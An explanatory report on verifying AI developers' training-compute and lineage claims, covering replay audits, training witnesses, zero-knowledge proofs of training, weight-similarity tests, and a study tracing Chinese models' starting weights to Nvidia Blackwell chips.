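Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip with the same software, data order and random seed, and got different weights each time. An auditor without the trainer's type of chip therefore has to allow some difference in the weights, which a dishonest trainer could exploit. *OVIG* (2026) warns that limits on this difference become easier to exploit as the replayed interval gets longer.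 It compares the gradients (the adjustments calculated during training) instead, and allows for the drift that chips produce in honest training.

Srivastava and colleagues removed the differences. The trainer calculates in 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits, which usually erases them. Sometimes a value falls so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds up and another rounds down. The trainer logs its choice in these cases, and the auditor copies it. The auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly for every pairing of the three chips, both when training a 23-million-parameter image model and when fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter language model. Out of millions of logged choices, the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 per step. The trainer's work took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor's 1.3 to 1.7 times. For the language model,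 the log took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights.

The protocol is "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless it has a reason for suspicion. If the client is suspicious, an auditor repeats the whole run. Trainer and auditor each build a Merkle tree over the digests of their checkpoints. If the final digests differ, they compare the trees from the top down, halving the range each time. With a digest for each of A's million steps, about 20 comparisons would find the first step where the two runs diverge. A judge would then rerun only that step to decide who was wrong. A trainer that refuses to supply a digest in time fails the audit.

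This could suit a lawsuit between A and B, since it produces one specific step to argue about. But the auditor has to perform at least 8×10²⁴ FLOP before the search can begin, which is too much computation for a routine check of A's certificate.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the replay to the developer's own machines. Their program runs alongside the training code, records every step, and repeats about 1% of the steps on the same chips with the same compiled code, so differences between chip models don't arise. An outsider checks only the signed record, which they call a witness, and doesn't have to repeat any training.

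Saving all the weights at every step would be too slow, so the program saves a sketch of them. It multiplies each table of weights by a small, fixed set of perpendicular vectors, which gives a much smaller table, and hashes the result. Anyone who receives the finished model can compute the same digest and look for it in the record. Different weights can have the same sketch, but Liu and Sharma prove that an attacker who changes a row without changing its sketch must alter more numbers in that row than there are vectors.

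The record of each step contains:

- the sketch of the weights before and after the step
- digests of the optimiser's state, which is the running information that the training program uses to scale its adjustments, before and after the step
- digests of the batch of data

Each record also contains the digest of the previous one and a signature from a key that the program uses once. The weights after one step have to match the weights before the next.

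The program decides whether to replay a step only after recording its result. It calculates a random-looking number from the record so far and a single-use code for that run, and replays the step if the number falls in the lowest 1%. The code stops A from abandoning unlucky attempts and trying again, because the verifier registers one attempt per code and rejects a run that A breaks off. Liu and Sharma estimate that without the code a cheater would need about 100 attempts, but at a 1% replay rate the number of attempts needed depends on how many steps are false. About one attempt in 152 would escape detection with 500 false steps, and about three in five with 50.

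A verifier can also use the record to check for a given text in the training data. The program hashes every passage of a fixed length in each batch, and the verifier hashes the passages of the text and looks for matches. A match shows that the text was in the training data, and if no passage matches, the recorded steps did not use it. Changing one comma was enough to hide a book in Sharif's Merkle tree, but here it would change only the passages that contain the comma, and the rest of the book would still match. A paraphrase would go undetected. To stop A from hiding data inside the training code, the program also measures the size of the compiled code.

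Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. With 1% of steps replayed, it almost always detected text that had been inserted, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. Choi and colleagues' method did not reliably detect inserted text. For the largest model, which ran on two chips, the system made training at most 19% longer and increased memory use by at most 11%. With a 19% slowdown, A's 50-day run would take about 59.5 days. This is only a rough estimate, because A's model is 50 times as large as the largest one tested and ran on 2,500 times as many chips.

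The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. In the worst case, an attacker alters the weights in a way the sketch can't detect, and the program's remaining check is comparing one randomly chosen weight. Liu and Sharma tested this by tuning a 100-million-parameter model to evade its own sketch, and the sketch detected every altered version they report. A's lie should be easier to catch than a narrow change, because 19 days of extra training changes nearly all the weights.

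One of two gaps that matter for a compute certificate is that the system doesn't certify the starting weights, so A could begin from its weights at day 19. The verifier receives those weights and could notice that they already predict text well, but a rule like Shavit's, under which the starting weights come from a public generator and a short seed, would be safer. For a modifier like B, which has to start from an earlier model, the verifier would compare the starting weights with the digest 7c1e…09af in A's certificate.

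The other is the cut in the middle, where 19 days of training are inserted as one step. As with VerifiableFL, the record contains only digests, so an outsider can't see how far the weights moved. An auditor could close this gap by also asking A for a full checkpoint about every thousand steps and looking for unusual jumps, as Choi and colleagues do.

The audit depends on the recording program. In theory, this program could come with a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. In their working version, Liu and Sharma instead scramble its code, hide its keys inside, and assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it. They describe their protection of the surrounding Python software as "best-effort". They asked an AI coding agent to forge a record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours, but they don't claim that this test amounts to a professional security audit.

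That may be enough for their first use, a public leaderboard for research models. But A could avoid a legal threshold by succeeding once, and would have months, its own engineers and full control of the machines. Running the program in a trusted execution environment would reduce the dependence on scrambled code, though D would then have to trust the chip maker.

### A second scientist as auditor

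*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has a second scientist do the replay. The first scientist posts the full training plan to a tamper-evident ledger, trains the model, and commits to the checkpoints. The second trains a reference model under the same plan, looks for unusual statistics in the first scientist's run, and then replays ten randomly chosen 50-step segments of it.

In tests on small models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, SciCheck rejected every run in which the scientist had tampered with the gradients or corrupted the training data. In other runs, the scientist skipped the last part of the training and filled in the record with copied statistics. No statistical detector could tell these from honest runs much better than chance, so only replaying segments caught them. If a share s of the segments is fake, the probability that all ten replays miss the fakes is at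 most (1 − s)¹⁰.

| Share of the run invented | Predicted to pass the replay | Passed the replay in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | At most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | At most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | At most 0.1% | 0% |

The excess in the first row came mainly from chance. One run passed because a replayed segment was partly genuine and the tolerance was loose. Replaying 29 segments would catch at least 95% of runs in which a tenth of the segments were invented.

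Replaying the ten segments took under a second and a half, but the whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mostly because of the reference run. That makes it infeasible for a model of A's size. The method as described also doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model, so a scientist could commit to one run and submit the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues note that comparing digests where segments meet would fix this. They didn't test the method against attackers who design false records to pass replay.

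| Method | Who repeats the steps | How much | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Auditor | Suspicious segments | 1 billion parameters, without replay | 1.3% of training compute, plus replay |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Auditor | The whole run | 117 million parameters | Up to 1.4× time for trainer, 1.7× for auditor |
| Liu and Sharma | Program on the developer's machine | About 1% of steps | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 1.19× time, 1.11× memory |
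| Nguyen and colleagues | Second scientist | 10 segments | 500,000 parameters | 1.5–2.3 retrainings |

### What replay adds to the compute figure

These systems can support A's claim about how many tokens it processed, but they don't measure FLOP directly. The token count is the only input to the architecture-based FLOP calculation that D has to take on trust. If the record runs unbroken from a random start to 7c1e…09af and covers 1.33×10¹³ tokens, the calculation gives A's figure of 8×10²⁴ FLOP without assuming a utilisation rate.

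Replaying the records from A, B and C would not remove the formula's approximations. The Frontier Model Forum tolerates approximations of up to 5%, and D needs all three certificates to be accurate within about 4.8%, so D might still be unable to tell whether the model is above the EU's threshold.

Like hardware attestation, replay covers only the steps that changed the weights. If A had trained an undeclared teacher model and used its answers as training data, every replayed step would still match.

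### Runs that A never declared

A developer can prove every step of one training run without disclosing another. Shavit suggests that companies start publishing digests of their training records now, but adds that this wouldn't prove they hadn't also trained undisclosed models. To rule those out, an auditor has to account for all the chips.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how this would work. The developer supplies verified records of every job in its data centres. The records must show that no job contributed to a forbidden run, and the jobs must add up to the chips' total capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that such accounting also makes replay more reliable, because it limits the spare compute a developer could use to invent a false record.

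An auditor could do a simple version of this check with A's cloud invoice. Suppose the auditor replays some steps on the same kind of cluster and finds that each takes 4.3 seconds. The 625,000 steps behind a claim of 5×10²⁴ FLOP would then take about 31 days. The invoice covers 50 days, so A would have to account for the other 19 with records that the auditor could also replay.

Timing the steps is a better check than adding up operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP although its chips performed 1.5×10²⁵, because they repeated many calculations to save memory. The Commission excludes such repeats from the count, so an honest certificate can leave a third of the chips' operations unexplained. An auditor who replays the steps with A's own settings would repeat those calculations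 too, so the replay time would match the original.

For chips that the invoice doesn't cover, Shavit proposes an international register of who owns each AI chip, with random inspections. To catch a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month, with 90% probability, among ten million chips worldwide, inspectors would have to check roughly 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips each, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. But the calculation guarantees a 90% chance of detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, so a run that exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by 5% could easily escape.

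## Can a developer prove its training run without revealing it?

To replay part of A's run, an auditor normally needs A's data, code and weights, which A may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need, because it convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Researchers have produced such proofs for small models and for a light form of fine-tuning. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang set out a design for much larger runs in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, but have not built it.

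### What the proof covers

Suppose a developer wants to prove how it made its model. It publishes digests of its dataset, starting weights, training program and final weights. It then proves that it knows a dataset, starting weights and a program that match the digests, and that running the program on the data for a million steps produces the final weights.

The verifier checks the proof with a short calculation, without seeing the documents, the gradients or the intermediate weights. Unlike a commitment alone, the proof would show that A trained on the committed dataset.

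A can extend the proof to facts about the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that its committed weights came from training on its committed data. An auditor can later choose a calculation on the weights or the data, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it is correct. For example, an auditor could learn what share of A's documents came from a list of publishers without reading the documents.

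### Why proving is expensive

To prove a calculation, the prover rewrites it as a list of equations, called constraints, and proves that they all hold. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a multiplication followed by an addition, done the way a chip does it, takes about 90 constraints, and that one chip can prove about a million constraints a second. A's 8×10²⁴ FLOP would become 3.6×10²⁶ constraints, and proving them one by one on A's 5,000 chips would take about 2.3 billion years.

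Most systems use mathematical shortcuts. Training consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and Freivalds' algorithm can check the result of a multiplication without repeating it. To check that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C multiplied by r. For tables with n rows and columns, this takes about n² operations instead of n³.

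The shortcut needs exact arithmetic. Chips round as they add, so the two sides of the comparison can differ slightly even when C is correct, and the check would then reject honest work. The proof systems also work in a finite field, a set of whole numbers that wraps around at a large prime, where the order of additions never changes the result.

These systems usually convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. With 14 binary digits after the point, the scale is 16,384, so 0.1 becomes 1,638, which represents 0.09998. The proof therefore covers a close approximation of the training calculation that the chips would normally perform. Functions other than multiplication and addition, such as the one that turns a model's scores into probabilities, need approximations or lookup tables, which can account for much of the computation needed to produce the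 proof.

### From small models to fine-tuning

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) formally defined this kind of proof and measured which parts of training require the most resources to prove. Kaizen, a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Katz and Papadopoulos, improved how proofs of many successive steps combine into one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls this essential for going beyond "toy training workloads".

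Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that a system called zkDL covered the training of image networks with tens of millions of parameters. They report that a later system, VeriLoRA, handled language models with 13 billion parameters, taking about 250 seconds to prove each step on one Nvidia A100 chip. VeriLoRA proved only a single step of fine-tuning, and only for a method called LoRA.

LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them, called adapters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, the adapter is two thin tables whose product has the same shape. At rank 8, these contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original table. The prover has far fewer updates to account for, but the training text still has to pass through the whole model.

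Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, used LoRA to prove whole fine-tuning runs, including their compliance with rules about the data. Before training, the developer commits to the starting model, the dataset and a list of rules covering the data's sources and licences, the training settings, and how much of each kind of data the run may use. The developer then proves each step, including that the batch came from the committed dataset, and folds the step proofs into one.

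They fine-tuned on up to 200,000 pairs of instructions and responses, in batches of 64, using a server with two to four chips. The results for texts of 2,048 tokens were:

| | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time per step | 16.8 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
| Peak memory | 23.6 GB | 37.9 GB |
| Time to check the final proof | 0.181 seconds | 0.183 seconds |
| Increase in the model's prediction error (perplexity) | 2.2% | 2.9% |

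The final proof was 4.1 or 5.7 megabytes, depending on the proof system. At rank 8, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours, and folding the proofs together took another 8.7 minutes on four chips. When the researchers changed the learning rate partway through a run, the proof failed. In a simulated audit, they capped medical data at 5% of each pass through the dataset, and the auditor confirmed the cap without seeing any examples.

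B could use a system like this to prove that its model started from 7c1e…09af, but the proof would take a lot of computing time. By the architecture-based formula, B's 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP correspond to 2.5×10¹² tokens, or about 19 million batches of the size Akgül and colleagues used. If each batch took 16.8 seconds to prove, one server would need about ten years, and 100 servers would need about five weeks. B would also have to train only adapters, and the time per batch would have to hold for a model of A's size.

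*zkLLMPoT* (2026) is a more recent system for proving the training of language models, and its code is planned for release after peer review. Proofs that a finished model gave a particular answer now exist for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

### A design for large runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid much of this cost by leaving the training calculation out of the proof. The developer trains on ordinary chips in their usual number formats and publishes digests as it goes. The proof later shows that randomly chosen parts of the work match those digests and follow the chips' own rounding rules, so nobody has to convert the model to fixed-point numbers. If A used the design, its run would go like this:

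1. Before training, A publishes one digest that combines the digests of its dataset, its starting weights and a training specification. The specification lists the model's layers, number formats, data order and random seeds, and A keeps it private. The auditor commits to a secret random number.
2. The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset. A runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
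3. At every training step, A's chips hash six tables of intermediate results in each layer. A adds the digests to a public chain and saves the weights.
4. A device belonging to the auditor copies and hashes the traffic between A's machines. Without it, A could publish consistent records of calculations that never took place.
5. When training ends, the auditor signs the last entry in A's chain and only then reveals its secret number. That number determines which steps, layers and table entries A must prove.
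6. A reloads the saved weights, reruns the chosen steps on its chips, and feeds the intermediate values into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that can prove a program ran correctly. The program inside it compares the values with A's digests, recalculates the chosen entries, and checks values that passed between machines against the auditor's record of the traffic.

The proof would be about 200 kilobytes, and the auditor could check it on a laptop in milliseconds. The auditor would learn the length of the run and could infer the number of layers and the model's rough size, but would not see the specification, the data or the weights. D would take no part in these challenges, so whether it should accept the proof second-hand is a separate question.

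The traffic device resembles the taps in Cankaya's proposal. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also allow a weaker version for early users, in which programmable network cards sign reports on the traffic and on their own software. This would work with existing clusters, but the auditor would have to trust the cards' maker and firmware.

Random sampling reduces the computation needed for the proofs. For each product of two tables, the program recalculates 4,605 entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of them is at most about 10⁻²⁰. For one training step of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, a full check of the multiplications would require about 5.5×10¹⁸ constraints. Sampling reduces the total for the whole step to 2.6×10¹³, but generating the proof would still take 1,024 chips about seven hours.

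The auditor also samples the steps, so the odds of detecting cheating are calculated as in a replay audit. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000, the chance of missing every false step is about 4 in 100,000.

Storage is a problem here too, because the auditor may choose any of the million steps. A would have to keep the weights from every step or save enough checkpoints and settings to recreate any step exactly. Alternatively, the auditor could divide the run into short periods and check each one before A deletes that period's weights.

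### A proved limit on compute

In the same design, A can commit to a maximum number of FLOP before training. Each step's proof then carries a running total:

**total after step t = total after step t − 1 + FLOP in step t**

The proof is valid only if the total is at or below the maximum. The specification determines the FLOP in each step, so nobody has to assume a utilisation rate. Each of A's steps takes 8×10¹⁸ FLOP. If A had committed to a maximum of 5×10²⁴ FLOP, it would reach the limit at step 625,000 and could not produce a valid proof for any later step. The extra work per proof is one addition and one comparison.

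A dishonest developer would try to keep the extra compute out of the record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider several ways to do this:

- **A trains a wider model than it specified.** The Merkle tree over the weights then has the wrong shape, and A can't open a randomly chosen weight correctly. Extra layers would show up as gradients that don't match the specification and as more traffic between machines.
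- **A trains on more data than it committed to.** To hide the difference between 8×10²⁴ and 5×10²⁴ FLOP, A would have to use uncommitted text in 37.5% of its steps. Ten random checks would catch this 99% of the time.
- **A runs more steps than it records.** The auditor's device would have seen the messages from a million steps, while A's chain had 625,000 entries.

By one estimate, checking only for these lies would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Checking the step count would also expose a developer that cut 19 days out of the middle of its record. Replaying 1% of the steps would nearly always miss such a cut.

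The design fixes the starting weights but doesn't prove that they came from a random generator, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave for a later version. A could therefore do the first 19 days of training on machines without the auditor's device and still pass all of the checks above. Shavit's rule on starting weights would prevent this, but it would not help with synthetic text that A generated on unobserved machines.

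A limit is also less useful to D than a total. Suppose A proved that its run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and B and C together added 2.5×10²⁴. D would know only that the total is below 1.25×10²⁵. To show that C's version is below the EU threshold, A would have had to prove a limit of 7.5×10²⁴, which its run exceeded. An upper limit can never show D that a model is above the threshold.

### How firm are the estimates?

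Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that zero-knowledge proofs would add an overhead of about 500,000 times the cost of training. At that rate, a proof of A's 50-day run would occupy its chips for about 68,000 years. Their own estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is an overhead of 2–10%:

| Source of overhead | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
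| Making the chips' results exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Projection; an early version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Projection |
| Proofs for a mix of small and large challenges | About 0.33% | Projection, for a $100 million run |

The two estimates are for different guarantees. The figure of 500,000 describes earlier methods, which prove the entire training calculation. The new design proves only a small sample of it, so a few false steps could go undetected. Most of its overhead comes from making the chips' results repeatable, which a replay audit may also require.

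Only the repeatability figure was measured in training, and it rose with longer texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. The test didn't use a common way of training large models, in which the chips in one machine share the work on each layer. For large messages, the fast method these chips use to add up their results isn't repeatable, and the repeatable alternatives cut bandwidth by 64–89%. The researchers think custom software could avoid this loss, but they haven't written it yet.

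The proofs are the least certain part. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has proved a complete training step for a language model in the number formats that chips use. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, a hundred-thousandth the size of A's. They call this the riskiest milestone and say failure would force them to redesign the protocol. They also warn that their assumed proving speed may be optimistic.

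A version of the usual mathematical shortcuts that tolerates rounding might cut the computation needed for the main part of the proof by a factor of 10 to 100. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) is part of this research, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimates don't depend on it.

Hardware faults could cause false alarms. Chips make a silent error roughly once per 10,000 to 100,000 hours of use. A's chips ran for six million hours in total, so A could expect 60 to 600 errors, and a single error looks the same as a deliberate change. An auditor who rejected every mismatch might reject an honest run, but excusing mismatches would let a dishonest developer pass off some deliberate changes as hardware errors.

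The design also leaves out several common kinds of training:

- **Mixture-of-experts models.** The model chooses which sub-networks process each token while it runs, so the specification can't list the calculations in advance. The proof would have to cover those choices too.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A can't commit beforehand to text that the model has yet to generate.
- **Training across several data centres.** Different companies may control the connections, and the auditor would need a device on each one.

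The auditor's device also can't monitor traffic between chips inside one machine. Even for the training it does cover, the design needs a device that hashes traffic at 400 gigabits a second or more, and a documented way to match that traffic to the model's calculations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by about mid-2029. They estimate that the alternative, special chips built for verification, would take six to ten years.

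### Which claims could the companies prove?

| Claim in the certificates | What exists now |
|---|---|
| B's or C's model came from its parent's weights | Prototypes for adapters; no proof for full fine-tuning of a model this size |
| The run used the committed dataset | Prototypes for adapters and small models; a design for A's run |
| The data met set limits, such as a cap on medical text | Prototype for adapters; a design for A's run |
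| A used 8×10²⁴ FLOP, or less than a stated limit | Design only, for observed machines |
| A started from random weights | Left open in the June 2026 design |
| A trained no undeclared teacher model | No proof of a single run can show this |

If C trained only adapters, it could attach a proof of its lineage sooner than A could attach a proof of its compute. D would still have no evidence of A's compute, which is the largest figure in the chain.

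The claims about data depend on accurate labels as well as on mathematics. Akgül and colleagues store each example's source and licence next to its text, and the proof counts examples by those labels. If A had labelled a pirated book as licensed before committing to its dataset, the proof would count the book as licensed.

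## What can a model's weights show about its origin?

Every check described so far requires the developer's cooperation. A has to keep records, run special software, or let an auditor's devices into its data centre. If A refuses, D still has the weights file it received from C, which contains some evidence of how the three companies made it. This evidence can sometimes contradict a certificate but can rarely confirm one.

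### Comparing a model with a suspected parent

Two developers who train the same design on the same text normally end up with very different weights, because each starts from different random values. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. If A has published its weights, D can calculate the correlation between a table of weights in C's version and the same table in A's. A value near 1 means the entries rise and fall together, and a value near 0 means they are unconnected.

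The correlation between two unrelated random tables of n weights is typically around 1/√n in size, or about 0.0002 for a table of 4,096 by 4,096. Trained weights aren't purely random, so D should also compare A's model with a few models known to have a different origin, to see how high the correlation gets between unrelated models.

Cosine similarity, a common alternative to correlation, doesn't subtract the average from each list first, so a high value can be mistaken for proof of copying. Suppose two unrelated models each contain a list of scaling factors with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The lists' cosine similarity would be about 0.99, while their correlation would be about zero.

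A developer could disguise a copied model by reordering the units within each layer. This doesn't change the model's answers, but it disrupts an entry-by-entry comparison of the weights, so D would have to match up the units first. A high correlation between two models' weights also doesn't show which model came first. If A and C both claimed to have trained the original, A would need an independent timestamp on its record of the weights to settle the dispute.

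If C offers its model only over the internet, D has to compare behaviour. It sends chosen prompts to a reference model and to C's service, then checks whether the answers show the same pattern. Many of these tests are designed to catch unauthorised copies, so they deliberately treat a model and its fine-tuned descendants as the same. This is useful for tracing lineage, but it doesn't help D find out whether C is serving the file with the digest 15f8…6ac7 or a compressed or altered version of it.

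*SeedPrints* (2026) argues that existing fingerprints are unreliable for tracing a model back to its pre-training because they depend on traits that emerge only after a lot of training. It instead uses a bias that comes from the model's random starting weights, which make even an untrained model favour some tokens over others. The researchers found that this bias stays measurable throughout training in models with Llama-style and Qwen-style designs. A match would be good but not conclusive evidence that two models share an origin, because two developers who happened to use the same design, software and seed (the number that determines a random sequence) could begin with identical weights without either copying the other.

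### Ancestry behind a country label

All these comparisons need a candidate parent model. D can test whether C's version descends from A's model, but it can't test against a parent it has never heard of or whose weights nobody has published.

The publisher's name is a poor guide to a model's possible parents. Cisco's *models dont have passports* (2026) criticises describing models as American or Chinese. A model may derive from many sources besides its publisher's own work. For instance, some models in the Nemotron family from Nvidia, an American company, build on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A contractor that relied on the publisher's nationality to meet the US government's preference for American systems could miss the Chinese parent.

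Cisco proposes describing a model's origin as a graph. The graph would include the base model, datasets, models that generated synthetic data, distillation teachers, reward models, merged checkpoints, training code and infrastructure, and the organisations involved. The specimen certificates cover only part of this. They have entries for parents and training data, and A's fuller compute entry adds teachers, but none has an entry for reward models. C's certificate would also need more than one parent digest if C had merged B's weights with someone else's.

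China AI Dispatch's *the base layer* describes a case of undeclared reuse, the "Rio" incident, in which somebody combined Chinese open models, including one from Nex, and presented the result as their own work. The model achieved leading scores on several benchmarks before anyone noticed the reuse. A publisher can't hide the reuse of open models for long, because anyone who suspects it can compare the weights, which outsiders couldn't do with a closed model.

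### Testing for a particular text

Suppose a publisher thinks that A trained on its books without a licence. Choi and colleagues' test relies on the fact that a model predicts text slightly better if it has trained on it, and the publisher can use the same effect. The publisher compares the model's prediction error on a book with its error on similar books that A can't have used, such as ones that came out after the model's release. An unusually low error suggests that the book was in the training data.

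Choi and colleagues had checkpoints from throughout the run, but the publisher has only the finished model, in which the advantage may have faded for text that A used early in training. Text that occurred many times in the data leaves a clearer trace than text that occurred once.

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false accusations when few of the candidates are real matches. In a hypothetical example, a test detects 20% of the books a model trained on and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A publisher applies it to 10,000 books, of which A used 100. The test finds 20 of those 100 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900, so about five out of six accusations are false.

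A model that continues a long passage word for word gives stronger evidence, because chance can't explain the match. It shows that the passage was somewhere in the training data, perhaps in a copy on a website, but not whether A had a licence. If A's certificate listed only court judgments and the model could recite a novel, the data entry would be wrong or incomplete. If the model couldn't recite the novel, D would learn very little, since models can't recite most of the text they were trained on.

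### Starting values that survived training

In November 2026, a study of published weights produced evidence about the chips developers used, a detail their documentation often omits. Hugging Face's *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* searched the documentation of almost 4,000 models for signs of particular hardware. It notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has not disclosed any use of Huawei's Ascend chips in its model cards or technical reports, although the press has widely reported it.

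Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, examined models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Six models the companies released from April 2026 onwards contain number patterns that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US restricts for export to China. Earlier models from the same companies match Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation.

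The method relies on how a chip produces random starting weights. PyTorch, the usual training software, generates them from a seed using an algorithm called Philox. The chip splits the job among many parallel threads, each with its own sequence, and the threads take turns filling the table of weights. A chip with three threads, a, b and c, would fill the first six places with a1, b1, c1, a2, b2, c2. With the same seed, a chip with four threads would start with a1, b1, c1, d1, a2, b2, so the value a2 moves from the fourth place to the fifth.

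Real chips have far more threads. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* gives 2,048 for each of the chip's processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, when the table is large. The three chip types in the study differ in how many of these units they have:

| Chip type | Processing units | Threads | Models that match |
|---|---|---|---|
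| Hopper | 132 | 270,336 | Earlier models from the four companies |
| Blackwell B200 or B300 | 148 | 303,104 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
| Blackwell GB200 or GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, Ling-3.1-flash |

Training overwrites nearly all of a model's starting values. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and if a token never occurs in the training data, its row may keep its original values. DePue looked for such rows and then searched for a seed and chip type that would reproduce them. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese news report on the study, the search covered about six trillion combinations.

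An accidental match is very unlikely, even among six trillion candidates. If a candidate only had to match the signs of 100 leftover values, a wrong one would pass with a probability of about 8×10⁻³¹, so the expected number of accidental matches would be about 5×10⁻¹⁸.

The researchers also tried to recreate the values on real chips. A B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows they selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the B300 matched 445 of these rows bit for bit and 16 closely, and that training had partly altered the other eight. An H100, a Hopper chip, produced no such matches. For the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. On a rented GB200, the researchers reproduced all 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3 with very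 high correlation.

They then tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched the disclosures every time. But the sample is small. If the 24 models were typical, the method's error rate could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. The tests on physical chips are stronger evidence for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 than this validation is for the other four models.

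DePue found one alternative explanation. An engineer could set up AMD's MI300X chip to use 148 or 152 units, which would put the values in the same places. The researchers ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because AMD's chips produced slightly different values, and they consider it very unlikely for the other five models.

### What the chip evidence leaves open

The match identifies the chip that generated the starting values. Unemployment Labs says this "supports, without proving" the inference that Blackwell chips were also used for training. Generating the starting values is a tiny part of the work, and a developer can do it on one machine and then train on others. Some coverage reported the inference as fact, including Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, which opened by stating that the models "were trained using" Blackwell chips.

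The weights also contain no information about where the chips were or who owned them. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the study doesn't claim to show that anyone broke export controls. Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries, and Tom's Hardware found no law against renting Blackwell chips that way. None of the four companies had commented in the sources The Vanguard reviewed.

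The study's chip counts are much less certain than the match. It estimates about 12,000 Blackwell chips for five large runs, including 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These numbers depend on assumptions about training time, the amount of data and chip efficiency, none of which can be read from the weights, and the researchers say they aren't confident in them. The cost estimates of $200–300 million for each of the two largest clusters also depend on an assumed price of roughly $70,000 per chip.

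Outside checks were still incomplete in mid-November. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently confirmed the results, but he doesn't name them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. He published the code, but according to Soha, the public files covered five sets of weights and left out DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Repeating them should be fairly easy, since the weights are public and anyone can rent the chips.

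The method may work less well on future models. A developer that wants to hide its hardware can overwrite the leftover rows before release with almost no effect on the model, which hardly uses those tokens. It could also plant false rows, since it can calculate which values a given chip would have produced if the researchers can. A missing Blackwell pattern is therefore weak evidence that a developer used something else, especially for models released after the study.

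### Using leftover values against A's certificate

A's compute entry lists 5,000 chips, each with a peak of 9.9×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which fits Hopper. Fine-tuning usually leaves the rows for unused tokens unchanged, so A's starting values may still be in the file that C sold to D. If they matched a Blackwell chip, D would have reason to doubt the entry, because 5,000 of those faster chips could have performed far more operations in 50 days. A could reply that it had used a Blackwell machine only to generate the starting values, and D would then need A's invoice or logs to check. The Hopper pattern is the same for the H100, H800 and H200, but the H100 and H800 have the same peak speed, so confusing them would not change A's count.

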